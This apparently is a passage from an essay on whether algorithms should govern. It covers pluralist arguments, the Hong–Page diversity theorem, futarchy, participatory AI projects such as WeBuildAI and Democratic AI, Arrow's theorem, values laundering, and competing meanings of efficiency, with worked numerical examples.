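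Tasioulas values participation because he thinks a good life consists of doing worthwhile things, so a government could not provide one by putting a happiness drug in the water. Taking part in politics also affirms that citizens are free and equal members of the community.

### Many deciders and their mistakes

Pluralists also have a practical argument, which is about what happens when somebody gets a decision wrong. Berlin borrows from John Stuart Mill the idea of "experiments in living": people try different things because nobody can be certain in advance what will work. In government, the argument has four steps:

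1. Separate deciders adopt different policies.
2. A bad policy harms only the people under the body that chose it.
3. The places that did something else provide a comparison, so somebody notices the harm.
4. The body that made the mistake copies a neighbour or loses the next election.

Suppose ten counties each write their own rule for rent aid, and each rule has a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault. On average, two counties will have a faulty rule. If one machine with the same fault rate writes a single rule for all ten, the average is still two ($0.2 \times 10$), but a fault affects either all ten counties or none. Suppose also that comparing counties reveals a fault within a year, while a fault that all ten share takes five years to find. The separate rules then cause an average of 2 county-years of harm, and the shared rule causes 10. To match the separate rules, the machine would need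 a fault rate of 4%, since $0.04 \times 10 \times 5 = 2$.

A sufficiently reliable machine would decide better than many separate people, and the advantage of having many deciders depends on their independence. Ten counties that buy the same software share its faults. A machine could also deliberately run a different rule in each county and spread the best one faster than ten councils would, but it would compare the rules only by the measures in its formula. If a rule prevented homelessness while humiliating everyone who applied, the data might look fine, whereas an opposition councillor or a local newspaper could raise a complaint that nobody had thought to measure. A separate argument, from economics, is that local officials may know things that a central system doesn't.

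Simulations give the argument some support. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) modelled agents who differed in what they knew. In the long run they did best when similar agents stayed together, because the groups then remained different from one another and kept producing new ideas. When the agents differed in ability instead, mixing them worked better. This offers some reason to let counties make their own decisions, although the simulated agents didn't face the pressures of budgets and elections that counties do.

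### Do diverse groups beat the best solvers?

The most famous result on this side of the debate is Lu Hong and Scott Page's finding, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), that a team picked at random can do better than a team of the best individuals. By diversity they meant differences in how problem solvers represent a problem and search for solutions. These need not coincide with differences in race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains.

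Their simulation uses a circle of 2,000 points, each with a value, and the aim is to find the highest. A "solver" is a list of three different numbers between 1 and 20, so there are $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ possible solvers. The solver (3, 7, 12), starting at point 100, checks point 103 and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks 7 points ahead of wherever it is, then 12, and repeats the list until none of the three steps improves its position. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck. A team of ten solvers chosen at random did better than a team of the ten with the best individual scores.

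The best solvers tend to be alike. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation, and three of her ten best solvers used the numbers 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. Solvers with the same three numbers get stuck at the same points, so one can't improve on another's answer.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Its main conditions are these:

- All the solvers agree on how good each solution is, and none ever moves to a worse one.
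- Every solver, working alone, sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution.
- Wherever the team gets stuck short of the best solution, some solver in the pool can improve on it.
- There is a single best solver, and copies of a solver do no better together than one of them alone.

Under these conditions, a large enough group chosen at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger pool.

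Thompson argues that the theorem is false as stated, because it fails if two solutions can have the same value, and that the corrected version is trivial. In her example, there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, which by assumption always find the best solution together. The best fifty from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver, which do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore shows that all the solvers together do better than the best one alone. This doesn't help an employer choose staff, because people, unlike identical algorithms, can divide up work.

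She also thinks the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew. When she built teams with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn replies that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. But he accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. Her test of diversity also has a weakness. It uses Hong and Page's score, which rates the solvers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they get stuck in the same places. A team can therefore score high without having the kind of variety that helps.

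Later work gives pluralists little reason to rely on the result. Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models and concluded in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem to argue for democracy. Romaniega (2023) calls her argument invalid and unsound, partly because it misstates the theorem's conditions. The relay also works only because every solver can recognise an improvement. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may do worse on complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate, and many political problems are like that.

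Even a perfect version of the theorem would fit poorly with pluralism, because it assumes that everyone agrees on how good each solution is, which Berlin and Waldron deny. At most, it supports using varied people to find the means to an agreed end. Its solvers are also algorithms, so if it has any implications for government, it supports a mixed team of machines at least as much as a parliament.

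### Livermore on friction

When many people share decisions, they can also stop one another. The law professor Michael Livermore argued in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, December 2025) that too much efficiency may be incompatible with liberal democracy. Officials object to orders, judges block them, and administrators demand reasons. This slows government down, but Livermore thinks it protects people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power.

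A minister might issue 1,000 orders a year, ten of them unlawful. Officials spend two weeks on each order and block six of the unlawful ones. If software instead carries out all 1,000 on the day they arrive, the official figures will show each order taking two weeks less and will count the six that officials used to block as completed work. No one could detect the loss of this check from figures on speed, like those from Dubai's utility.

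Livermore reserves "algocracy" for algorithms that support human institutions, and uses "algoarchy" for a system without the people who could resist. Putting a human in the loop doesn't prevent an algoarchy if that person just clicks "approve". He wants institutions in which people can argue and refuse, and often do.

He concedes that procurement in Albania may be a good place to use algorithms, because corruption there is a recognised problem and comparing bids looks like a technical task. But contracts can also help bring a new community into the political system, or support local leaders who might challenge the government. A system built to stop an official from favouring his cousin might stop this too, though a human auditor may also find it hard to tell the two kinds of favour apart.

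Friction can obstruct good policies as easily as bad ones. Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, recalls that American courts struck down about 150 laws on labour relations and working conditions between 1885 and 1930. He doubts that letting judges overrule elected legislatures makes a society more just. He and Livermore both want to keep decisions with people, but they disagree about which people should be able to block those decisions. Livermore doesn't say how much resistance is enough, and his argument is strongest when the alternative is none at all.

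A machine built to refuse unlawful orders might do so more reliably than a frightened civil servant, but whoever can change its instructions can also remove the refusal. A minister who wants a thousand officials to obey has to persuade, replace or frighten many of them, and some will talk to journalists.

### Minorities, delay and representation

Human institutions have often silenced the minorities that pluralists want to protect. Berlin himself says that democracies have sometimes suppressed liberty while remaining democratic. A group with 10% of the electorate can lose every vote for decades. An optimiser with a firm limit on how badly it may treat anyone could serve that group better.

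Waldron answers that majority rule is legitimate only under certain conditions. Everyone must be able to take part on equal terms, with freedom of speech and association, and the community must take each person's interests seriously. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006), his best-known argument on the subject, also assumes a society committed to rights. Pluralism therefore doesn't excuse a majority that ignores a minority, and the case for keeping decisions with people is weaker wherever those conditions fail. Handing decisions to a machine wouldn't easily solve the problem, because a majority that won't vote to protect a group has little reason to put a limit protecting that group into the machine's formula.

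Delay can kill, as when an ambulance arrives late. Tasioulas's cancer example suggests that a pluralist can let a machine decide where people agree on the aim and accuracy is what matters. The machine could choose which ambulance to send, while people argue about whether to spend more on reaching remote villages quickly. This works less well in an epidemic, when a government may have only days to decide whether to close schools and has to weigh children's education against other people's lives. People can agree on some rules beforehand and review the decision afterwards, but they can't foresee everything, and sometimes people will die because the argument takes too long. A pluralist has to accept those deaths or make an exception for emergencies, which governments may then be slow to end.

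One objection is that AI could represent more views than a parliament does. A few hundred members represent millions of people, and most members belong to a handful of parties. AI could survey every adult in the country and keep track of opinions that no party holds.

Tasioulas notes that proposals for rule by algorithm often assume that the point of politics is to add up preferences. A pluralist will object that even the best method of doing this leaves out the arguing through which people change their minds. A resident may come to a meeting determined to keep the car park, hear a neighbour explain that she can't get her wheelchair past it, and go home wanting something else. A survey taken that morning would have recorded both views accurately, but it wouldn't have given the neighbour a chance to persuade him.

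This answer makes parliaments sound more inclusive than they are, since most citizens never take part in such an argument and get little more than a vote every few years. A machine that collected everyone's objections and presented them to members of parliament might give people a larger part in politics. Pluralists have no reason to object, so long as the members still have to debate what they are told and then vote on it.

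## The case for people setting the goals and machines choosing the means

Berlin thought that machines could settle political questions only if people first agreed about the ends of life. Under one compromise between the efficiency argument and pluralism, people would vote on the ends, so they would not need to agree beforehand, and machines would find the best way to achieve them. For example, the residents of a county would vote on how much a court interpreter matters compared with a family's home, and software would work out how many of each the budget can buy and who should get them.

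This division gives both sides most of what they ask for. Voters keep an equal say over values, but they no longer need to know whether rent aid prevents more homelessness than a new shelter, which few of them have time to find out. The machine forecasts and searches, which it is supposed to do better than people. Similarly, a passenger can tell a taxi driver where to go without knowing the streets. Sætra accepts government by AI only if people set the goals.

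### Christiano's division of labour

The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), describes a version of this arrangement for human governments. Citizens choose the aims of society, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. The aims can include rights and fair procedures as well as results such as less poverty. Citizens also choose the trade-offs between aims, precisely enough to guide policy. "More liberty and less crime" would be too vague, because it leaves open how much of one to give up for the other. Citizens may not choose aims that conflict with the values democracy rests on.

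As *values only voting* (2017) explains, Christiano accepts that voters don't know enough to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one. He doesn't think this disqualifies them, because people routinely rely on doctors and mechanics without understanding their reasons. Aims are different because society recognises no experts on them. Some people probably think about aims better than others, but Christiano says nobody could identify those people in a way that a pluralistic society would accept.

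He also thinks the model is incomplete. Citizens who set the aims are hardly in control if they have no idea whether the government is pursuing them. They need factual knowledge to be reasonably confident that it is, and he follows the economist Anthony Downs in expecting this knowledge to be uneven. Affluent and educated people know more about politics, and politicians pay more attention to them. A machine could help by reporting its progress on each aim in plain language, but citizens with no other source of information would have to judge the machine by its own reports.

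### Hanson's futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposes choosing the means by betting. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", and he calls the system futarchy. Its means come from a market rather than a computer, but it shows in unusual detail how a government could connect a voted goal to an automatic way of choosing policy, and AI systems could do much of the betting. As Hanson describes it in *Futarchy*, it works like this:

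1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. They might start with gross domestic product and add health, leisure, inequality, happiness and the environment.
2. Somebody proposes a policy.
3. Speculators bet on what welfare will be if the policy becomes law and, separately, on what it will be if it doesn't.
4. If the market clearly estimates that welfare will be higher with the policy, the policy becomes law.
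5. Officials later measure welfare and pay out the bets whose condition came true. They cancel the others and return the stakes.

Suppose the proposal is a flood wall, and a contract pays $1 for each point on a 100-point welfare index in ten years. The contract trades at $62 on condition that the government builds the wall and at $60 on condition that it doesn't, so the government builds it. A trader who expects the index to reach 65 with the wall can buy the first contract at $62. She makes $3 if the government builds the wall and she is right, and gets her $62 back if it doesn't build the wall. Her purchase also moves the price slightly towards her estimate, which passes her knowledge on to the government.

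Hanson thinks markets gather information better than committees do because people who bet without knowing much lose money and eventually stop. He points out that racetrack odds beat racing experts, that orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. The outcomes in these examples are soon known, but bets on policy would take years to settle. Many decisions, such as giving rent aid to 100 tenants in Pennsylvania, are also too small to visibly change a national index.

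The prices can also be misleading. Suppose traders think the government is likely to go ahead with the wall only if tax revenue is strong that year. Building it would then be a sign of a healthy economy, so the first contract would cost more than the second even if the wall did nothing. Making adoption fully automatic reduces this problem, because politicians can no longer pick the moment. But it also removes one of the safeguards Sætra insists on, the ability to step in when the market is wrong.

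In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy both adds up people's values and gathers information, and that he would replace only the way it gathers information. His plan therefore depends on democracy adding up values well enough to produce a formula. He describes futarchy as untried. His 2013 paper *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* works through 33 design issues that a government would have to settle.

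### An algorithm for donated food

Researchers have built small systems that partly achieve the compromise. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes more than 100 times a day each, and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient shortens volunteers' drives, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient may not be the neediest.

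Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people involved to settle this trade-off. Over a year they worked with an initial group of 23 participants drawn from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, 15 of whom completed every individual session. The method had four steps:

1. Each participant compared pairs of possible deliveries, which differed in things like distance, local poverty and how long the recipient had waited since its last donation. Software learned from the answers how much weight that person gave to each factor.
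2. Participants who wanted to could also write their own scoring rule. They then saw how each version decided some examples and picked the one closer to their views.
3. When a donation came in, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients.
4. The system combined the rankings by the Borda rule. With three recipients, a model's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its last gets none, and the recipient with the most points goes to the top of the list.

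The charity's staff received the list as a recommendation, with an explanation of each option's score. When Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on past donations, it distributed them more fairly than the dispatchers had, without making the journeys less efficient. Participants were confident that their models represented them. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions.

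This is probably the closest anyone in this debate has come to letting people write the objective themselves. But the people who eat the food had no models of their own. The researchers explain that they lacked contact details for these recipients and that most had no experience of how the deliveries worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers also chose which factors the models could use, keeping those that came up often and had reliable data, so participants couldn't include something they cared about if nobody recorded it, such as whether a pantry treats its visitors kindly.

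### A redistribution rule that competed for votes

In a more ambitious experiment, a group mostly at the AI company DeepMind had a machine invent a rule for sharing wealth and tested whether people would vote for it. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which used an online game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then determined each player's share.

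If the rule shares the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin ($1.6 \div 4$), so each player does better by keeping everything and taking a share of what the others put in. If the rule returns each player's own contribution with the 60% added, everyone has a reason to contribute, but those who started with less stay behind.

The researchers first recorded how people played and trained simulated players to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software tries many options and shifts towards those that score well, to find the rule that won most votes from the simulated players. New groups of people played under this rule and under a rival, and voted on which to use for another round with money at stake. The researchers fed the new data back into the simulation and repeated the process. The finished rule beat three standard rivals in its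 main test, which had 2,508 participants.

| Rival rule | How it shares the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player put in | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of what they had. Its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule, its closest rival, disappeared in the most unequal games, where it got 47.4% of the vote.

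The experiment shows that software can find a popular rule that isn't on the usual list, but it doesn't quite show people setting goals and a machine choosing means. The researchers set the goal, which was to win votes, and the machine decided how to weigh equality against reward for effort, a question that divides political parties. The players never said what they thought was fair, and could only say which of two results they preferred.

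Winning votes is also a risky goal for anyone in a minority. Koster and colleagues trained a second rule on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When the starting amounts were unequal, it paid mostly the three poorer players and little to the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of 736 participants preferred the original rule. So the rich player was protected by being able to withhold contributions. Tenants facing eviction have nothing comparable to withhold, so a rule that gave them little might keep winning votes.

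*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar methods for designing auctions and taxes. In a real tax system, people can't play ten rounds under each rule before they vote.

### A software delegate for every citizen

The physicist César Hidalgo proposes giving each citizen a personal bot trained on that citizen's answers and data. The bots would negotiate with each other to write and approve laws, which could reduce or end the role of politicians. This is roughly the system the food charity's participants used, extended to a whole country and every subject. The bots would choose means as well as ends, so voters would not have to separate the two.

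Lechterman accepts that laws made this way might reflect a fuller picture of what people want than a vote for a candidate every few years. But he sees a high risk of poor laws, since politicians have skills and access to expertise that most citizens lack. He also thinks people with more education and free time might train better bots. His more fundamental objection, which the pluralists also make to surveys, is that the bots would leave citizens out of the debate through which they form their preferences.

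Governments find it hard to collect opinions well even on a single system. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the food project as evidence that participation can align an algorithm with local values, but warns that repeated consultations without visible results wear people out, and that scaling them up to a whole country is complex. Allegheny County, which has the rent aid model, has also used software since 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls its hotline. The county says it sought the community's views at meetings, including six about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) found no record in the official documents that the county had received and considered, or even rejected, what earlier research with affected families had documented.

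A council could write an excellent goal after meetings like these and still lose people's trust. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people who live under a system ask whether its objectives are good and also what right anyone had to set them. Families who find no sign of their evidence in the record have little reason to think they helped set the objectives.

### Arrow's theorem

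All of these schemes need a way to turn many people's goals into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow published a famous result in 1951 about how hard this is. It concerns rules that take every voter's ranking of at least three options and produce a single ranking for the group. In its usual modern form, the theorem says that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the voters hold.
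- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on what they think of C.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Suppose three residents rank three uses for a county's last $1 million.

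| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rent aid | Interpreters | Tax cut |
| Ben | Interpreters | Tax cut | Rent aid |
| Cara | Tax cut | Rent aid | Interpreters |

Rent aid beats interpreters by two votes to one, since Ana and Cara prefer it. Interpreters beat the tax cut by the same margin, and so does the tax cut against rent aid. Each option loses to another, so the majority has no first choice to give a machine. If the county holds two votes in a row, whoever sets the order picks the winner. For example, if the county votes first between rent aid and interpreters, and then between the winner and the tax cut, the tax cut wins.

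The Borda rule that the food project used always gives a consistent ranking, but it breaks the fourth condition. Suppose three models rank a shelter first, a food pantry second and a school club third, while two models rank the pantry first, the club second and the shelter third. The pantry gets 7 points, the shelter 6 and the club 2, so the pantry gets the food. If the club closes and drops off the list, the shelter beats the pantry by 3 points to 2, although every model still ranks those two in the same order.

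Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a perfect general method for turning rankings into a goal, whether people or computers do the counting, but it doesn't show that people can never agree on one. Cycles arise only under particular patterns of disagreement. They don't arise if, for example, the options can be ordered from less spending to more and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. When Koster and colleagues ran a tournament among a range of sharing rules with their simulated voters, one rule came out strongest, so at least in that case the majority did have a favourite.

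The theorem also assumes that voters can only rank the options. If they can score how strongly they feel, and the scores are comparable between people, adding them up can meet conditions like Arrow's. Suppose the residents score each option out of 10. Ana gives rent aid 10, interpreters 4 and the tax cut 0. Ben gives interpreters 10, the tax cut 2 and rent aid 0. Cara gives the tax cut 10, rent aid 9 and interpreters 0. The rankings are the same as before, but rent aid now wins with 19 points, against 14 for interpreters and 12 for the tax cut.

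Escaping the impossibility requires comparing strength of feeling between people, because, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970, measuring each person's on a private scale is not enough. But nobody can be sure that Ana's 10 means as much as Ben's. Voters can also exaggerate. If Ben gives the tax cut 10 instead of 2, it wins with 20 points, and he avoids rent aid, the option he likes least. A machine that inferred people's feelings from their behaviour might be harder to fool this way, but it would still need a way to compare one person's feelings with another's.

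Christiano is untroubled by results like Arrow's because he thinks the point of democracy is to share power equally, not to discover a collective will. On his view, cycles are a problem that citizens have to deal with on equal terms. This works fairly well for a parliament, which can manage without one consistent ranking, but an optimiser needs one. Somebody has to break the cycle by choosing a goal that a majority would have voted to replace.

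### Discovering goals while choosing means

Even a perfect voting method would need voters who know what they want. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that on complicated questions people usually don't know this in advance. They find out how much they value one thing compared with another by choosing between policies that offer different amounts of each. One of his examples is an official who must move tenants out of buildings due for demolition. The official wants to empty the buildings promptly, find the tenants suitable homes and avoid friction with people in the areas they move to. The official can hardly rank these aims in the abstract, because the ranking depends on how much friction a particular plan would cause and how many weeks it would save.

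Lindblom also noticed that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. Liberals in the US Congress supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it because they hoped unions would then demand less from private pension plans. If Congress had needed to agree on the purpose first, it might not have extended the insurance. Having people set the goals and machines choose the means would require people to begin with the part of politics on which they find it hardest to agree.

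The food project supports Lindblom's point but suggests a way to deal with it. Participants chose between particular deliveries instead of weighing "equity" and "efficiency" in general, and anyone whose views changed while writing a rule could answer a fresh set of comparisons. However, Lee and colleagues found that their way of asking people to build a model may have influenced the beliefs it recorded. Whoever designs the questions has some influence over the goals. Ivanković, in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, tests Christiano's division of labour against the related problem that people's choices depend on how the options are presented.

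### Values laundering

If means and ends are hard to separate, a machine that officially chooses only means will end up choosing some of the ends. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system settles a question of values while appearing to do a neutral calculation. He sorts the work of government agencies into three types:

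- In routine decisions about individual cases, such as benefit claims and permits, officials match facts to fairly definite rules. AI could do much of this well, if people can understand and contest the results.
- In technical rulemaking, such as setting air quality standards, officials combine science, economics and policy. AI could help to analyse and explain the evidence, but shouldn't replace expert judgement.
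- In major choices between values, such as privacy against security, AI should make the choice clearer by showing the trade-offs and who would win or lose. It should not make the decision.

Value judgments are easiest to pass off as technical ones at the boundary between the second and third types. Suppose a legislature tells a machine to reduce deaths from air pollution "at reasonable cost". Lowering the legal limit by one unit would save 200 lives and cost $3 billion, or $15 million per life. Whether or not the machine lowers the limit, it has judged whether $15 million is a reasonable price for a life, but the public sees only a technical standard. Caputo's own description of rulemaking includes deciding how much cost a given reduction in risk justifies, so his second type already contains choices of the third.

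Human experts do this too, and Caputo notes that scholars have described scientific advice to governments as a kind of values laundering. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to revise a single number, its standard for fine particles in the air, and in the process it handled 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble. Few citizens could find the value judgements in that material. An AI that pointed them out would be an improvement, as long as the agency didn't control how the AI described them.

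Caputo's earlier paper *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) asks when handing over a decision is acceptable. It is about using AI to govern AI, but it draws on the law of government agencies in general. Legislatures have long given power to bodies that know more than they do and may not share their aims, so Caputo thinks that relying on a more expert delegate is not always a mistake. He takes several conditions from this experience. The task should be specific and limited, guided by what American courts call an "intelligible principle", and people should perhaps keep some of the most important questions for themselves. The delegate should consider the evidence and give its true reasons, not a justification invented afterwards. The public should be able to comment, because the people a decision affects often know things that the delegate doesn't.

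One of Caputo's examples is the level of risk at which an AI system needs a full safety evaluation. A machine could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. This would give the machine a narrower role than the compromise usually does. The "intelligible principle" may also be a weak protection in practice. Caputo notes that the US Supreme Court declined in 2025 to revive the doctrine that limits how much power Congress can hand over, and an instruction can be clear enough for a court while leaving a machine to choose most of the values.

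### Revising the goals in rounds

Defenders of the compromise can reply to Lindblom that people could change their goals after seeing what society is like when it pursues them, as Christiano already expects citizens to do. A machine could speed this up by forecasting the results before anyone acts.

Suppose a county tells an optimiser to spend $1 million keeping as many households as possible in their homes. The optimiser gives $4,000 each to 250 households with small debts and nothing to families who owe $10,000, because the same money saves fewer of them. Residents object when they see the list, so the council reserves $300,000 for those families. The optimiser calculates that the county can now help 30 families with large debts and 175 other households, 205 in all, which is 45 fewer than before. The council can accept that or try a smaller reserve. Nobody had to know at the start how much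 weight to give the families with large debts, and the trade-off is visible, which makes it harder to pass off a value judgement as a technical result.

This is a good answer, but it changes the proposal. Residents now judge means as well as ends, much as Lindblom said they would, and the machine becomes an adviser that quickly works out the consequences. That suits a council choosing one budget, but an agency that makes a million decisions a month can put only its general rule through such rounds. People would see the individual cases afterwards, if at all.

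Rounds also give power to whoever decides which plans people see. With preferences like Ana's, Ben's and Cara's, a majority would always vote to replace the current plan with some other one, so the process stops wherever the machine, or its operator, stops offering alternatives. People with time to attend every round may also not be typical of the county. Revising a goal helps only with later decisions, so a family that loses its home under the first version doesn't get it back when residents correct the goal.

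## What "efficient" means and which values it contains

Efficiency compares what comes out with what goes in, so nobody can measure it before deciding what counts as output, what counts as input and whose gains count. A council that tells a machine to be efficient without deciding these things has not yet given it a goal. People who decide them differently can disagree about whether a plan is efficient even if their calculations are all correct.

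Suppose an electricity grid has 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) to share out on a cold night, and three customers want it:

- A rich district would pay $300 per MWh for up to 40 MWh.
- An aluminium smelter would pay $200 per MWh for up to 80 MWh.
- A poor district would pay $100 per MWh for up to 60 MWh.

Together they want 180 MWh, so somebody has to go without. A machine can easily find the best plan, but which plan is best depends on the machine's objective function.

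| Objective | Rich district | Smelter | Poor district | Value at what customers would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise willingness to pay | 40 | 60 | 0 | $24,000 |
| Serve homes first | 40 | 0 | 60 | $18,000 |
| Maximise tonnes of metal | Any share of the other 20 | 80 | Any share of the other 20 | $16,000 to $22,000 |

To maximise willingness to pay, the machine supplies the highest bidder first and works down until the electricity runs out, which gives a total of $40 \times 300 + 60 \times 200 = 24{,}000$. If it had one more MWh, the smelter would get it and the total would rise by $200. The shadow price of a scarce resource is how much the best attainable value of the objective would rise with one more unit of it, so the shadow price of electricity under this plan is $200 per MWh. This is useful because the grid's operator can see from it that a spare generator that costs $150 per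 MWh to run is worth starting.

The value of electricity depends on what someone has told the machine to maximise. If the objective is tonnes of metal, the smelter already has all the electricity it can use. Another MWh would produce no more metal, so its shadow price is zero. By that objective, the operator should leave the generator off, even though at least 80 MWh of household demand is still unmet.

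### Technical efficiency and counting in joules

Technical efficiency means getting the most of one stated output from given inputs. Once somebody has stated the output, engineers can usually measure the efficiency without much argument. An ordinary electric heater turns 1 MWh of electricity into 1 MWh of heat, while a heat pump, which draws warmth from the air outside, might deliver 3 MWh from the same amount of electricity.

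If the poor district had heat pumps, 20 MWh would keep it as warm as 60 MWh does now. The district would pay the same $6,000 for a third of the electricity, or $300 per MWh, so even a machine that maximised willingness to pay would serve it before the smelter. The plan would then give 40 MWh to the rich district, 40 to the smelter and 20 to the poor district, worth $26,000 in total. Somebody has to buy the heat pumps, but on the night every home is warm and the smelter still runs. People with very different values can welcome a gain like this, which is probably why technical efficiency is so useful for promoting the efficiency argument.

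A physical standard of efficiency seems to offer a way to avoid disputes about value, and the technocrats of the 1930s hoped for this when they designed energy certificates. Joules have advantages as a unit. They don't change with fashion or subsidies, and an energy audit can expose a boiler that wastes half its fuel even where gas is so cheap that the owner hasn't noticed. A planner who counts energy also can't allocate 120 MWh when only 100 are available.

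But the first two plans in the table both use exactly 100 MWh, so comparing their energy use can't help anyone choose between them. A machine that minimised energy use would switch everything off. One that minimised energy per unit of output would need a definition of output, such as metal or warm flats, and physics doesn't determine how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

Saved energy is worth only what somebody can use it for. If people save 10 MWh on the cold night, the smelter can use the electricity, and the saving is worth $2,000 at the shadow price of the first plan. The same saving is worth nothing on a windy night in June when turbines are producing more electricity than anyone wants and nobody can store it.

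### Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks efficiency

Economists need a standard for cases when people want different outputs. The most cautious one is Pareto efficiency, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A state is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

Suppose no money changes hands, and each customer cares only about how much electricity it gets. Then maximising willingness to pay and serving homes first are both Pareto efficient, because giving more electricity to one customer would mean taking it from another. So is every other way of sharing out the full 100 MWh without giving a customer more than it can use. Pareto efficiency therefore can't settle who should be cold. It does rule out waste, including the metal plan if the machine leaves the last 20 MWh idle, since a district could use that electricity at nobody else's expense.

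With side payments, serving homes first is no longer Pareto efficient. The smelter could offer the poor district $9,000 for its 60 MWh, which the district values at $6,000 and the smelter at $12,000, so each would gain $3,000. The plan that maximises willingness to pay is still Pareto efficient, because the smelter would want at least $12,000 for the same electricity and the district values it at only $6,000.

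In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that ranks far more plans. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they pay. When the plan switches from supplying homes first to supplying the highest bidders, the smelter gains $12,000 and the poor district loses $6,000. The smelter could cover that loss and keep $6,000, so the change passes, even if the smelter pays nothing and the district spends the night without heating.

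The $6,000 is what the poor district would pay for electricity it doesn't have, and its income limits that amount. If the homes already had the electricity, they might refuse to give it up for less than $250 per MWh, or $15,000 in all. The smelter couldn't afford to compensate them, so the move would fail the test. The opposite move would fail too, because a district starting without electricity could still offer only $6,000. Whichever plan is already in place would therefore stay, so somebody has to decide who owns the electricity before the machine can work out the efficient way to use it.

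### Welfare weights

Another approach is to add up people's welfare and let some of it count for more. With $u_i$ for the welfare of person $i$ and $w_i$ for the weight on it, the total is

$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

Maximising willingness to pay is a special case of this formula, in which welfare is measured in dollars and every dollar has a weight of 1. Choosing equal weights is still a value judgement. If a dollar does more for a poor family than for a rich one, counting dollars equally gives less weight to the poor family's welfare.

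If the poor district's dollars have a weight of $w$ and everyone else's have a weight of 1, serving homes first is worth $12{,}000 + 6{,}000w$ and the other plan is worth 24,000. Serving homes first is therefore worth more when $w$ is greater than 2. Changing the rich district's weight would not affect this result, because that district gets its 40 MWh under either plan.

There are two reasons to choose a weight above 1. First, an extra $100 probably improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's, which researchers can investigate, although not very precisely. Second, helping people who are badly off may matter more even when the improvement is the same size, and data can't settle whether it does.

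Governments sometimes quantify this. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for judging public spending, suggests dividing the median income by a household's income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. A household on half the median income then gets a weight of about 2.46, which would make heating the poor district the efficient plan if the people who gain from the smelter had median incomes. With an exponent of 1, the weight would be exactly 2 and the plans would tie. In 2023 the White House budget office let American agencies use a similar method with an exponent of 1.4, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025. A new government can therefore change which plan is efficient without changing the grid.

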